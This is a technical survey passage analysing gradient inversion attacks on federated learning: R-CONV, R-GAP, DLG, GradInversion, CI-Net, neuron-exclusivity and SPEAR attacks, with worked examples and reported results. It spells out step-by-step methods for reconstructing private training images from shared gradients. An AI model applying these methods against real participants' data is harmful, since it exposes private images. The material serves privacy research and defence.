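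The attacks also ran on different networks, and R-CONV's had fewer filters. Having fewer filters makes reconstruction harder, so R-CONV's low errors are more impressive. But it also makes the systems to solve smaller, so some of R-CONV's 93-fold speed advantage over R-GAP may come from the network rather than the attack.

The PSNR values in the paper appear to be about 48 dB too high, because they combine errors on a scale from 0 to 1 with a maximum pixel value of 255. The paper gives R-GAP 77 dB, at which the error would be invisible, but a mean squared error of 0.0056 corresponds to about 22.5 dB.

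The filter requirement gives an independent check on the results for CNN6-O. Zhu and Blaschko give the layer sizes of CNN6, and the table is based on the assumption that CNN6-O differs from CNN6 only in its last convolution.

| Convolution | Input map | Filters | Minimum from HW/K² | Minimum allowing for stride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 4×4, stride 2 | 32×32 | 12 | 64 | 64 |
| 2: 3×3, stride 2 | 16×16 | 36 | 29 | 64 |
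| 3: 3×3 | 8×8 | 36 | 8 | 8 |
| 4: 3×3 | 8×8 | 36 | 8 | 8 |
| 5: 3×3, stride 2 | 8×8 | 64 | 8 | 16 |
| 6: 3×3 | 4×4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The last four convolutions have enough filters, but the sixth has only one more than the minimum. If two of its three filters are off everywhere, only nine equations remain for 16 unknowns, and the attack fails at that layer. The first two convolutions have too few filters, so the attacker also needs weight constraints. In the second convolution, the positive outputs supply more than enough of these constraints if half the outputs are on.

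The difficulty is in the first convolution, which has 3,072 unknown pixel values but only 576 gradient constraints. Exact reconstruction therefore requires at least 2,496 of its 3,072 outputs (81%) to be positive. If only half are positive, the attacker is 960 equations short. Yet the paper shows high-quality reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images from CNN6-O with ReLU. If these are exact, either an unusually large share of the first layer's outputs were positive or that layer kept an invertible activation.

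LeNet-O raises the same difficulty for colour images. The original LeNet has 12 filters in its first layer and needs 71% of their outputs to be positive, and LeNet-O has no more than 12 filters. Handwritten digits are easier because they have only one channel. For a 28×28 digit and 12 filters with half their outputs positive, there are 1,176 weight constraints and 300 gradient constraints for 784 pixels. Exact reconstruction from a ReLU network is therefore plausible for digits, but not from gradient constraints alone.

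### Did earlier work undervalue gradient constraints?

Eltaras and colleagues argue that earlier research overlooked the importance of gradient constraints and therefore estimated risk inaccurately. As evidence, they report that in some layers an attack needs less than 5% of the constraints that earlier work reported.

The last convolution of CNN6 supports the figure. It has 73,728 gradient constraints with 128 filters and 1,728 with three, or 2.3% as many. But the layer has only 1,024 unknown inputs, so the original network had about 72 times as many gradient constraints as it needed. With three filters, Zhu and Blaschko's index is 1,024 − 1,728 − 48 = −752. Because this is still negative, the existing method already predicted that an attacker could recover this layer's input from the reduced network.

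The criticism also misrepresents what Zhu and Blaschko claimed. When they wrote that a convolutional network has far fewer valid gradient constraints, they were comparing it with the fully connected network it converts to. They also wrote that weight constraints far outnumber gradient constraints in the layers nearest the image. Neither statement implies that gradient constraints are unimportant in deep layers. R-GAP already used every gradient constraint and read the slopes from the recovered outputs, as R-CONV does, and Chen and Campbell's linear systems also included both kinds of constraint. R-CONV's contribution is to show that the attacker can ignore weight constraints in deep layers and solve for each channel separately, which greatly reduces the computation the attack requires.

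The risk formula in the two R-CONV papers is itself inaccurate. For the number of weight constraints, both papers print

((H + 2p − K)/S + 1) · F,

where p is the padding and S the stride. The expression in brackets is the number of positions along one side of the image, so it should be squared:

((H + 2p − K)/S + 1)² · F, rounding the division down.

The printed number of gradient constraints, K²F, covers only one input channel, and the total for all C channels is CK²F. LeNet's first layer has 3,972 constraints in total for 3,072 unknowns, and R-GAP recovers the images almost exactly with sigmoid activations. The printed formulas give only 492 constraints, 192 from the weights and 300 from the gradients, so the layer would count as safe by the test in Eltaras and colleagues.

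## Gradient matching on convolutional ReLU networks

Unlike R-GAP and R-CONV, gradient matching uses the gradients of all layers at once. It also runs on networks with pooling and skip connections, and on batches of several images. ReLU makes it harder to search for an image whose gradients match.

### One step of the search

Suppose the attacker already has the label. Write G(x′) for the gradient that the dummy image x′ produces and G* for the observed gradient, and leave out the penalty for unnatural images. The simplest objective is

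D(x′) = ‖G(x′) − G*‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the entries. To reduce it, the attacker needs to know how fast each entry of the gradient changes with each pixel. If a table J holds these rates, with one row per weight and one column per pixel, then

∂D/∂x′ = 2Jᵀ(G(x′) − G*),

and one step of the search replaces x′ with x′ − η ∂D/∂x′, where η is a small step size.

G is already a derivative, so J contains second derivatives, taken once with respect to a weight and once with respect to a pixel. For a network with a million weights and a 32×32 colour image, J would have about three billion entries. The software avoids writing J out by backpropagating twice, first to get the dummy's gradient and then through that calculation to get the effect of each pixel. Geiping and colleagues estimate that a step takes roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary training step. They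 ran up to 24,000 steps per attack, though they note that several hundred can be enough with better-chosen step sizes.

Each entry of a weight gradient is an output signal times an input. Changing a pixel can alter the input, the signals arriving from later layers and the slope of the activation function. A sigmoid's slope varies smoothly, so its second derivative appears in J. But a ReLU's slope is 0 or 1, so its second derivative is zero except at z = 0, where it does not exist. J therefore describes the effect of a pixel change only while no unit switches on or off.

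*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) describes a more severe form of this problem in attacks on saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a network's score. These maps are derivatives of the score, and in a ReLU network their own derivatives are zero, so they give the attacker's search no direction to follow. The paper replaces the ReLU's slope with a smooth approximation during the search. In gradient matching, J is not all zeros, because layer inputs and the loss still vary with the image even when no unit switches.

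### A unit that switches

A single ReLU unit is enough to show the difficulty. Its input to the ReLU is z = wx + b, with w = 1 and b = −1, and the loss is half the squared distance between the unit's output and 3. For a private input of 2, the output is 1 and the signal is −2, so the participant sends gradients of −4 for the weight and −2 for the bias.

A dummy x′ above 1 turns the unit on. Its gradient is x′(x′ − 4) for the weight and x′ − 4 for the bias, so the objective is

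D(x′) = (x′ − 2)⁴ + (x′ − 2)².

This has one minimum, at the private input. When x′ is 1 or less, the unit is off and the dummy's gradient is zero, so D jumps from 2 to 20 as x′ falls to 1 and stays at 20 below that. A search that starts at 1.5 finds the private input, but one that starts at 0.5 never moves because D is flat there.

Suppose the private input is 0.5, so that the participant sends two zeros. Every dummy at or below 1 matches perfectly. Above 1, the objective D is (x′ − 4)²(x′² + 1). At x′ = 2, D decreases to the right, so the search moves away from the private input and ends at 4, where the prediction is exactly right and the gradient vanishes. Just above 1, D is about 18, and neither its value nor its slope indicates that it drops to zero at 1.

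With a sigmoid, the unit always passes back some signal and D changes smoothly. A leaky ReLU replaces the flat stretch with a gentle slope but keeps the jump. With a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs, the signal still changes a hundredfold when the unit switches.

When a convolutional filter switches on at one position, it immediately adds a term, g_p u_p, to its kernel's gradient, and the new signal also changes the gradients of earlier layers. Each jump may be small in a wide network, but one step of the search changes every pixel and can switch many units. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), which studies a different search on ReLU networks, allows for such jumps by adding constants to its smoothness bounds. These constants measure how abruptly the gradient can change near a switching point.

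### Distances and optimisers that tolerate the jumps

Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han introduced DLG in 2019. It uses the Euclidean distance and the L-BFGS optimiser, which estimates the curvature of the objective from recent steps to choose the next one. The slope of D already contains second derivatives, so the curvature of D involves third derivatives. Geiping and colleagues point out that higher-order derivatives are discontinuous in ReLU networks. DLG avoided this problem by attacking networks with sigmoid activations and random weights.

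Training a smooth network degraded DLG's reconstructions almost as much as moving to a deeper network with ReLUs. When Geiping and colleagues tested DLG's distance and optimiser with 16 restarts, reconstructions averaged 46 dB on an untrained sigmoid LeNet, 13 dB on the same network after training, and 10 dB on an untrained ResNet.

They made three changes. The first was to replace the Euclidean distance with the cosine distance,

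1 − ⟨G(x′), G*⟩ / (‖G(x′)‖ ‖G*‖),

which, as Bouros and Liavas note, is insensitive to the size of the gradients. Geiping and colleagues argue that the size mainly reflects how well the model already fits the image, while the direction contains information about its content. In a trained network the gradients are much smaller, but their direction remains useful.

The second was to use Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of the slope for each pixel and needs no estimate of curvature. Adam received only the sign of each slope, so a sudden large value counted no more than a small one. Both this change and the cosine distance make the search depend less on curvature and scale, which ReLU and training make unreliable, but neither adds information about the image.

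The third change, a penalty on total variation, does add information. Total variation sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the penalty makes up for missing equations by assuming that neighbours are similar. With all these changes, the attack did worse on the untrained LeNet, where the original method already worked, averaging 18 dB instead of 46.

The cosine distance can also make different images indistinguishable. In a two-class ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies every entry of the gradient by a common factor. In the small network from the twin-inputs example, the gradient at (0.5, 1) is 1.92 times the gradient at (1, 2), so the cosine distance between the two gradients is zero. The darker copy, (0.5, 1), has lower total variation, so its combined objective is lower than that of the true input.

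Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove the general point in *Generative Gradient Inversion via Over-Parameterized Networks in Federated Learning* that, with a total-variation penalty, a false image can have a lower objective value than the real one. Biases and additional classes generally remove the exact scale ambiguity, but not this risk.

### Information from batch normalisation

*See through Gradients* (Yin, Mallya and colleagues, 2021) presented GradInversion, which takes its assumptions about images from the attacked network. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using its mean and variance over the batch and stores long-run averages of both. GradInversion penalises dummy images whose channel means and variances differ from the stored averages at any convolutional layer.

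In a ResNet, batch normalisation comes between a convolution and its ReLU, so the statistics include the negative pre-activations that the ReLU sets to zero. But they provide few equations. The first layer of a ResNet-50 has 64 filters, which give 64 means and 64 variances, while one 224×224 photograph has 150,528 pixel values. The penalty works mainly by excluding images that would produce unusual activations somewhere in the network.

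GradInversion also replaces some of the positional information that convolutions obscure. It runs several searches from different random starts, which tend to find the same object in slightly different places. It then aligns the results, averages them, and penalises each search for deviating from the average.

Yin and colleagues tried to reconstruct batches of eight ImageNet photographs from the gradient of a trained ResNet-50. They also tested DeepInversion, an earlier method that generates images from the labels and the network without using the gradient.

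| Method | Uses the gradient | Batch-normalisation statistics | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | No | None | 10.0 | 1.351 |
| Gradient matching alone | Yes | None | 10.8 | 0.919 |
| DeepInversion | No | Long-run averages | 10.1 | 0.728 |
| GradInversion | Yes | Long-run averages | 11.2 | 0.633 |
| GradInversion | Yes | Exact values for the batch | 12.9 | 0.484 |

DeepInversion scored better on LPIPS than gradient matching alone, although its images had little visible connection to the originals. Images can therefore score about 0.7 on LPIPS because they look realistic, even if they recover no private content. Adding the gradient and the agreement between searches improved the score by 0.095, and replacing the long-run averages with the exact statistics improved it by another 0.149.

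The gradient does not contain these exact statistics. In some forms of distributed training, participants send them separately to keep batch normalisation consistent across devices. GradInversion's best results therefore measure what the gradient and the statistics reveal together.

Reconstructions from a trained network can also contain details that were not in the private photograph. In images reconstructed from a trained ResNet-152, Geiping and colleagues found that the species was recognisable but some features had shifted towards what is typical of the class, such as bluer feathers on a capercaillie and larger eyes on an owl.

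### Information from image generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns from a collection of images to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. An attacker who has one can search for these numbers instead of for the value of every pixel. The generator fills in details that the gradient does not determine. *GIFD* (2023) notes that searching only over these numbers limits which images the attack can reconstruct and how well it generalises.

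Guo and colleagues tested how much such an attack depends on the gradient. They found that the label and the image generator determined nearly all of the output of GGL (generative gradient leakage). With a generator trained on ImageNet and random noise in place of the participant's gradient, GGL still produced pictures of the right kind of object as long as it had the correct label. When they gave it real gradients from CIFAR-100, whose pictures differ from ImageNet's, the results did not resemble the originals even in subject.

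Zhang and colleagues' attack, CI-Net, starts with an untrained convolutional generator and adjusts its weights until its images produce the observed gradient. A convolutional generator tends to produce natural-looking images before it can produce noise, so its architecture acts as an assumption that the training images look natural. In one test, CI-Net recovered four photographs almost perfectly but failed on four images of random noise with the same generator design. Its success with photographs therefore depends partly on the generator's bias towards natural images.

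The generator must also be large. For a target network with 0.33 million parameters, generators with 8 or 16 channels did poorly, while one with 128 channels reached a structural similarity close to 1. Zhang and colleagues also tested CI-Net on a ResNet-18, but they replaced its ReLUs with sigmoids. With 128 CIFAR-10 images per batch, CI-Net averaged 31.4 dB, against 11.1 dB for the next-best attack. With 24 ImageNet photographs at 256×256 pixels, it averaged 19.6 dB, against 8.0 dB.

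They also found that a close match between gradients does not guarantee a good image. Another generator, searching for 128 CIFAR-10 images, reached an average mismatch of only 5 × 10⁻⁵, yet many of its images were blurred and looked little like the originals. An attacker therefore cannot rely on a low mismatch as a sign of success. The result does not prove that several batches share the same gradient, because the match was not exact.

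### Why sigmoid networks are easier to attack

The table collects the comparisons of activation functions mentioned earlier, from Zhu and Blaschko for LeNet and from *SPEAR* for CI-Net. The third row adds a test in which Zhu and Blaschko started DLG from R-GAP's result.

| Attack and network | Measure | Sigmoid | ReLU type |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLG on LeNet | Mean squared error | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻² (leaky) |
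| R-GAP on LeNet | Mean squared error | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ (leaky) |
| DLG on LeNet, starting from R-GAP's result | Mean squared error | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ (leaky) |
| CI-Net on a fully connected network | PSNR | 38.0 dB | 15.6 dB (ordinary) |

R-GAP's near-perfect result with leaky ReLU shows that the gradient contained enough information to recover the image, so DLG failed because of its search. The third row is the clearest evidence, because DLG started almost exactly at the right image and moved away from it. With the sigmoid, the same combination improved on R-GAP in only 8% of DLG's usual number of steps.

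Zhu and Blaschko suggest that the sigmoid's higher condition numbers force DLG to a more accurate solution, because errors grow from one layer to the next. But a high condition number means that some errors in the input barely affect the equations, which normally makes those errors harder for a search to remove. Twin inputs, which exist with leaky ReLU but not with the sigmoid, may explain some failures from random starting points. They probably don't explain the third row, where the search started close to the true image and ended with a typical pixel error of only about 2% of the full range.

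Guo and colleagues offer a different explanation for CI-Net. In their ResNet-18 experiments, CI-Net worked with the sigmoid and failed with other activations, including leaky ReLU and GELU. They found that most inputs to the activation functions lay between −2 and 2, where the sigmoid is nearly a straight line. Each layer then transforms its input almost linearly, which simplifies the search.

The range is unsurprising, since batch normalisation rescales each channel to a variance of about one. Backpropagation uses the sigmoid's slope, which falls by 58% over this range, from 0.25 at the centre to 0.105 at the ends, even though the sigmoid's output looks almost straight there. The slope of tanh, which is equally smooth, falls by 93% over the same range. CI-Net fails with smooth activations such as GELU, which supports the idea that smoothness alone is not enough for this attack.

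Some attacks work without near-linearity, though. In *How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) used gradient matching with cosine distance and total variation to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images from the gradients of trained networks. The reconstructions averaged only 11.3 dB on ResNet-50, which uses ReLU. They averaged 36.2 dB on Swin-T, a vision transformer, and 31.9 dB on ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers. Both of these use GELU, which is strongly curved between −2 and 2 but has a continuous slope.

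Zhang and colleagues name the activation layers as one cause, along with the normalisation layers and the stem, which first processes the image. The stem makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to GELU. In the standard ConvNeXt-T, the stem cuts the image into 4×4-pixel squares and computes 96 numbers from each square's 48 pixel values, with no activation function directly afterwards. This gives twice as many weight constraints as unknowns.

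ReLU alone does not prevent gradient matching either. On fully connected ReLU networks, *SPEAR* reports that Geiping and colleagues' attack averaged 26.5 dB on batches of 50 small photographs with layers of 400 units, and 32.8 dB on batches of 100 with layers of 2,000. Each unit in a wide layer contributes a smaller share of the gradient, and the layer provides many more equations than a convolution does.

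The jumps in ReLU's slope best explain DLG's failure on LeNet, because L-BFGS depends on curvature and the image was recoverable. For CI-Net, which searches through a second deep network, near-linearity is a plausible explanation but a less certain one, since no experiment varied it separately from the activation's other properties.

### Performance on realistic networks

Guo and colleagues ran the most systematic recent tests of passive attacks, mainly on ResNet-18. For gradient matching over pixels, they used the attack of Geiping and colleagues with 24,000 steps. Reconstructions got worse with deeper ResNets, trained weights, larger batches and higher resolution, which mattered more than batch size.

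Images with the same label were harder to separate. For batches of four CIFAR-10 pictures, the attack averaged 22.0 dB when all the labels differed, 20.0 dB when two matched, 18.4 dB when three matched and 14.0 dB when all four did. The cosine similarity between one image's gradient and the batch's gradient rose from about zero to 0.95, so a dummy that resembled one image could nearly match the whole batch's gradient. Training causes a related problem by making the gradients of different images more alike.

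Guo and colleagues also derive a bound in which the total error grows with the square root of the number of pixel values in the batch. The proof assumes a smooth, strongly convex objective, which has a single minimum, but a ReLU network does not provide such an objective. This growth rate also implies a constant average error per pixel, so the bound does not explain why PSNR falls.

Studies disagree on how depth affects reconstruction. Geiping and colleagues' reconstructions of ten CIFAR-10 images averaged 22.0 dB on ResNet-18 and 21.0 dB on ResNet-50, and wider versions of ResNet-18 leaked more. Guo and colleagues found that a single image on ResNet-50 was harder to recover than a batch of 64 on ResNet-18. Yin and colleagues' GradInversion worked better on ResNet-50 than on ResNet-18, and best on a ResNet-50 with stronger pre-training. A better-trained network may make the gradients harder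 to match while giving GradInversion a better model of natural images.

Federated averaging weakened the attack further. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues measured 11.5 to 15.2 dB when the server knew the participant's training settings and could simulate the local steps, and 10.5 to 11.6 dB when it treated the whole update as one gradient. They conclude that gradient matching poses a limited threat in practice. But the attack they tested dates from 2020 and uses neither batch-normalisation statistics nor agreement between several searches.

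Leakage also varies widely between images, which averages don't show. Geiping and colleagues could still recognise several pictures from a batch of 100, and in their single-image tests two photographs of tench leaked heavily while one of a black swan leaked almost nothing. Yin and colleagues measured how often a reconstruction was closer to its own original than to any similar image in the dataset. This was true of about 28% of images in batches of 48 on ResNet-50, and of nearly twice that share when the batches were made up of the images with the largest gradients in their classes.

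## Separating the images of a batch

Gradient matching adjusts all the images of a batch together, so an error in one image can offset an error in another. When a fully connected layer is followed by a ReLU, an attacker can often separate the images first. An image that switches a unit off adds nothing to that unit's row of the gradient, and the attacker can use these absences to match each contribution to its image.

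### Two images

Suppose the batch contains two images. In an untrained network, each image switches on about half the units, so about a quarter of the units are on for the first image only, a quarter for the second only, a quarter for both and a quarter for neither. The table shows eight such units for the inputs (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.3). The signals already include the averaging over the batch.

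| Unit | Signal, image 1 | Signal, image 2 | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Weight ÷ bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | (0.08, 0.36, 0.20) | 0.4 | (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0 | (−0.04, −0.18, −0.10) | −0.2 | (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | (0.32, 0.04, 0.12) | 0.4 | (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) |
| 4 | 0 | −0.2 | (−0.16, −0.02, −0.06) | −0.2 | (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | (0.20, 0.20, 0.16) | 0.4 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) |
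| 6 | 0.3 | −0.1 | (−0.02, 0.26, 0.12) | 0.2 | (−0.1, 1.3, 0.6) |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | none |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | none |

The attacker doesn't know the signals but can compute the last column. Units 1 and 2 both give the first image because their rows are multiples of it, and units 3 and 4 likewise give the second. Units 5 and 6 give mixtures. Two mixtures match only if both units combine the images in the same proportion, which rarely happens by chance, so a vector that appears more than once is almost certainly an image. Checking for valid pixel values would not be enough to identify the images, because unit 5's mixture also has valid values.

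In a layer of 400 units, about 100 rows would repeat each image. As shown earlier, such rows become rare as the batch grows. With 512 units, each image has on average two such rows in a batch of eight and 0.008 in a batch of 16.

### Exclusively activated neurons

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call a unit that is on for only one input of the batch an exclusively activated neuron. In *Exploring the Security Boundary of Data Reconstruction via Neuron Exclusivity Analysis*, they show that an attacker can reconstruct a batch from the gradients of a fully connected ReLU network if every input has at least two such neurons in the last ReLU layer and at least one in each earlier one.

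The attack starts at the network's last layer. For each class, the derivative of the loss with respect to the class's score is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. Suppose these derivatives are (0.2, −0.7, 0.5) for one input, and two units are on for that input alone, with activations of 1 and 3. The gradients of the weights from these units to the three classes are then (0.2, −0.7, 0.5) and (0.6, −2.1, 1.5). Dividing each list by its first entry removes the activation and gives (1, −3.5, 2.5) for both. From the matching ratios, the attacker can tell that the two units belong to the same input. Only the second class has negative gradients, so the attacker also knows that it is the input's label.

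The attacker then works backwards through the layers. An exclusive unit's row in the weight gradient is a multiple of one input's activations in the previous layer, so its non-zero entries show which units that input switched on there. One of those units is also exclusive, and its row gives the pattern for the layer before that. Once the attacker has every activation pattern, each gradient entry gives a linear equation containing only the inputs that switched on the corresponding unit. The attacker solves these equations with a least-squares solver for sparse systems. The ratios leave one number per input undetermined, which the attacker guesses from a narrow range or finds by binary search.

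Pan and colleagues leave biases out of this analysis. If the first layer has biases, dividing an exclusive unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient already recovers that unit's image exactly. The longer method is then useful mainly for identifying which rows belong to a single image.

They tested the attack on batches of eight that met the condition, in a network with one hidden layer of 512 units. The reconstructions averaged 48.1 dB on CIFAR-10, 35.5 dB on photographs of faces and 19.9 dB on retinal scans, and all the labels were correct. Geiping and colleagues' attack averaged 12.5, 11.6 and 5.0 dB on the same data.

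If each image switched each unit on half the time, independently of the others, about 1.5% of batches of eight would meet the condition with 512 units and 44% with 1,000. Pan and colleagues measured over 60% on retinal scans with 1,000 units. They also report 35.1 dB for batches of 128 faces, but they had first altered the images slightly so that every image had exclusive units. That result shows that the solver works on large batches, but not how often unaltered batches of that size meet the condition.

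They prove a limit as well. If a batch has more inputs than the first layer has units, the layer has fewer units than its input has values, and no input has an exclusive unit there, then infinitely many other batches produce the same gradient. A short argument shows why. Because the layer has fewer units than inputs, some pattern v satisfies Wv = 0, so the layer doesn't respond to it. Add c_1 v to the first image, c_2 v to the second, and so on. No pre-activation changes, so nothing later in the network changes either. The first layer's weight gradient changes by

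(c_1 δ⁽¹⁾ + c_2 δ⁽²⁾ + …) vᵀ.

With more images than units, the lists of signals δ⁽¹⁾, δ⁽²⁾, … cannot all be linearly independent, so some numbers c, not all zero, make the bracket zero. An image with an exclusive unit must keep c = 0, but some of the others can still change, so the gradient does not determine the whole batch. In one test with seven first-layer units and a batch of eight, Pan and colleagues constructed images that were mostly unrecognisable but whose gradient matched that of the original batch to within 10⁻⁸.

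### Removing one image to expose the next

An image without an exclusive unit may gain one once the attacker has removed other images from the gradient. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes a passive attack based on this idea. The attacker divides each row of the first layer's gradient by its bias gradient, which gives one candidate image per unit. For each candidate and each possible label, the attacker uses a copy of the network to predict the bias gradient of the units that produced the candidate. The prediction matches the observed value for a real image with the right label, but almost never for a mixture of images. The attacker then computes the gradients of the confirmed images, subtracts them and repeats the division on the remainder.

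To start, the attack needs a unit that is on for exactly one image in the batch. Large batches can have such units because some units are rarely on. If each unit had an independent 50% chance of being on for each image, the chance that a given unit was on for exactly one of 100 images would be about 10⁻²⁸. Each image is the average image of the batch plus a deviation, so a unit's pre-activation is a constant shared by all the images plus a part that depends on the deviation. A unit with a strongly negative constant stays off for ordinary images and switches on only for an unusual one. In the tests, the attack recovered unusual images first, such as dark photographs.

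The network in these tests had one layer of 1,000 ReLU units and random weights. The table gives the share of images that the attack recovered exactly.

| Images | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The attack stops when every remaining row mixes at least two unknown images. In one batch of 256 images, it removed 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images in five rounds, for a total of 61, and then stopped.

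These results depend on the constant that the images share. When Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi used weights that summed to nearly zero for each unit, the constant nearly vanished on photographs and they recovered almost no images. Centring the pixel values around zero before they enter the network also makes the average image small, so the network should leak far fewer images in this way.

### Groups of units that one image switches off

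An exclusive unit is off for every image but one. *SPEAR*, an attack that Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues published in 2024, instead looks for a group of B − 1 units that are all off for the same image, where B is the batch size. In a layer of 200 units, about 100 are off for a given image, so for a batch of 20 there are more than 10²⁰ such groups of 19.

The attack relies on the low rank of a fully connected layer's gradient. If the columns of a matrix X are the images and the columns of a matrix Δ are their signals, then ∇W = ΔXᵀ. The attack has five steps.

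1. The attacker factors the gradient as ∇W = LR, where L has one column per image and R one row per image. (L is a table here, not the loss.) The rank of the gradient gives the batch size. Many such pairs exist, and a standard method, the singular value decomposition, supplies one. If the images are independent of one another and so are their signals, exactly one B-by-B table Q converts the pair into the true one: Δ = LQ and Xᵀ = Q⁻¹R.
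2. The attacker picks B − 1 rows of L at random and computes their kernel, the direction q for which every one of these rows gives zero.
3. The attacker computes Lq and keeps q only if the result contains enough zeros. For a layer of 400 units the threshold is 39.5%, which rejects a correct direction less than once in 100,000 times.
4. The kernel gives each direction only up to scale. The bias gradient is the sum of the images' signals, so the attacker finds the multiples of the kept vectors Lq that add up to it.
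5. There are usually more than B candidates. The attacker starts with the B that give the most zeros and are independent, and computes the images they imply. The layer's weights then show which units these images would switch on. The attacker swaps candidates to increase the share of entries where a zero signal coincides with an inactive unit and a non-zero signal with an active one. A perfect match ends the search.

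For 20 colour images of 32×32 pixels, Q has 400 entries, while the images have 61,440 pixel values. The attacker needs no labels and no assumption about what the images look like.

To see why step 2 works, suppose image i switches off all the sampled units. Their rows in Δ then have a zero in column i. Because Δ = LQ, the same rows of L give zero when multiplied by column i of Q. If these rows of L are linearly independent, their kernel is one-dimensional, so column i of Q spans it.

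If no image switches off every unit in the group, the kernel is a linear combination of several columns of Q, and Lq combines the signals of several images. Lq is then zero at the B − 1 sampled units by construction, and elsewhere only where all of those images are off. In a layer of 400 units with a batch of 20, Lq has about 200 zeros for a correct direction and about 19 for a combination of all the images.

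In the example with two images, B − 1 is 1, so the attacker samples a single row. Let R consist of the weight gradients of units 5 and 6. The rows of L are then

(0.5, 1), (−0.25, −0.5), (1.5, −1), (−0.75, 0.5), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0), (0, 0).

Sampling unit 1 gives q = (2, −1), because 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0. Then Lq = (0, 0, 4, −2, 2, −1, 0, 0), which is ten times the second image's signals. Sampling unit 3 gives q = (2, 3) and ten times the first image's signals. Unit 5 is on for both images. Sampling it gives q = (0, 1) and Lq = (1, −0.5, −1, 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 0), which has three zeros instead of four. The bias gradient is a tenth of the sum of the two correct results, so the columns of Q are (0.2, 0.3) and (0.2, −0.1). Multiplying R by Q⁻¹ returns (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.3).

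### What the sampling costs

With 16 images, the probability that a particular image switches off 15 random units is 1 in 2¹⁵. Any of the 16 images will do, so one sample in 2,048 gives a correct direction. The attacker needs all 16 directions, and by the end most correct samples repeat ones already found, so the full set takes about 54 correct samples on average, or about 111,000 samples in total. Allowing cautiously for groups whose rows are not independent raises the total to the 1.8 × 10⁵ that Dimitrov and colleagues give.

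Each further image roughly doubles the cost. A batch of 50 would take more than 10¹⁵ samples.

The limit is therefore mostly computing power. In a network with six layers of 200 units, the attack exactly recovered 99% of batches of 20 images. This was true of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, the small photographs of TinyImageNet, and ImageNet photographs at both 224×224 and 720×720 pixels. Each batch took less than three minutes. Resolution hardly matters because Q stays the same size.

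At a batch size of 24, the success rate in this network fell to 63% because more batches exceeded the attacker's limit of two billion samples. The formula predicts about 4 × 10⁷ samples for 24 images. Sample counts for layers of 2,000 units followed the formula closely, and the attack recovered every batch. Layers of 200 units required about 20 times as many samples, which brings the typical batch close to the limit. Wide layers are easier to attack because their random groups behave more like independent ones.

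The attack worked equally well on batches with a single label, which are hard to separate by gradient matching, and recovered 98% of them. Training the network made the attack slightly easier on handwritten digits, except around the 1,000th step of one run, when some images had unusually few zeros.

Noise destroys the exact zeros, so Dimitrov and colleagues loosened the thresholds and sampled B + 1 rows at a time to make the solution more stable. They clipped each image's gradient to a maximum length and added noise about as large as a typical entry of the first layer's gradient. PSNR fell from 118 dB to about 29 dB, so the reconstructions were no longer exact, but the pictures were still clear. Clipping alone had no effect because it multiplies all of an image's signals by the same factor. That factor leaves the zeros in place and cancels out when the attacker sets the scale.

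Local training steps also did little to weaken the attack. In one test, each participant went through its 20 images 20 times in random groups of five, for a total of 80 steps. The attack recovered 97% of the updates. An image that isn't used in a step adds only zeros to that step's signals.

For larger batches, Dimitrov and colleagues combined the attack with gradient matching. Even a blurred reconstruction from gradient matching shows roughly which units an image switches off, so they sampled only from the units that seemed most clearly off for the same image. They recovered all ten test batches of 50 images and six of the ten batches of 100.

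### Searching for the zeros

*SPEAR++*, by Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025), replaces the random sampling of step 2 with an optimisation. It looks for directions q of length 1 that minimise the sum of the absolute values of Lq's entries. L comes from a decomposition that gives every such Lq the same Euclidean length. Among vectors of equal length, those with few non-zero entries have the smallest sum. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, but their sums are 1 and 1.4. An optimiser can reduce this sum in small steps because it changes gradually with q, unlike a count of zeros.

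This is an old problem in signal processing called sparsely used dictionary learning, where the goal is to express data as combinations of a few unknown building blocks. Bakarsky and colleagues run a million searches from random directions, each for 500 steps, and then filter, select and scale the results as before. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 batches they recovered almost perfectly, with an average PSNR above 90 dB.

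| Units per layer | Batch size | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 25 | 77% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

A simpler optimiser recovered 77% of the batches of 210, though it did worse on narrower layers. The table suggests that each layer width has a maximum batch size, above which more and more of the million searches end at directions that belong to no image. This maximum grows slightly more slowly than the width. Bakarsky and colleagues conclude that the running time now grows polynomially with the batch size. But every run used the same number of searches, so the tests directly show only that this number is enough for batches below the maximum.

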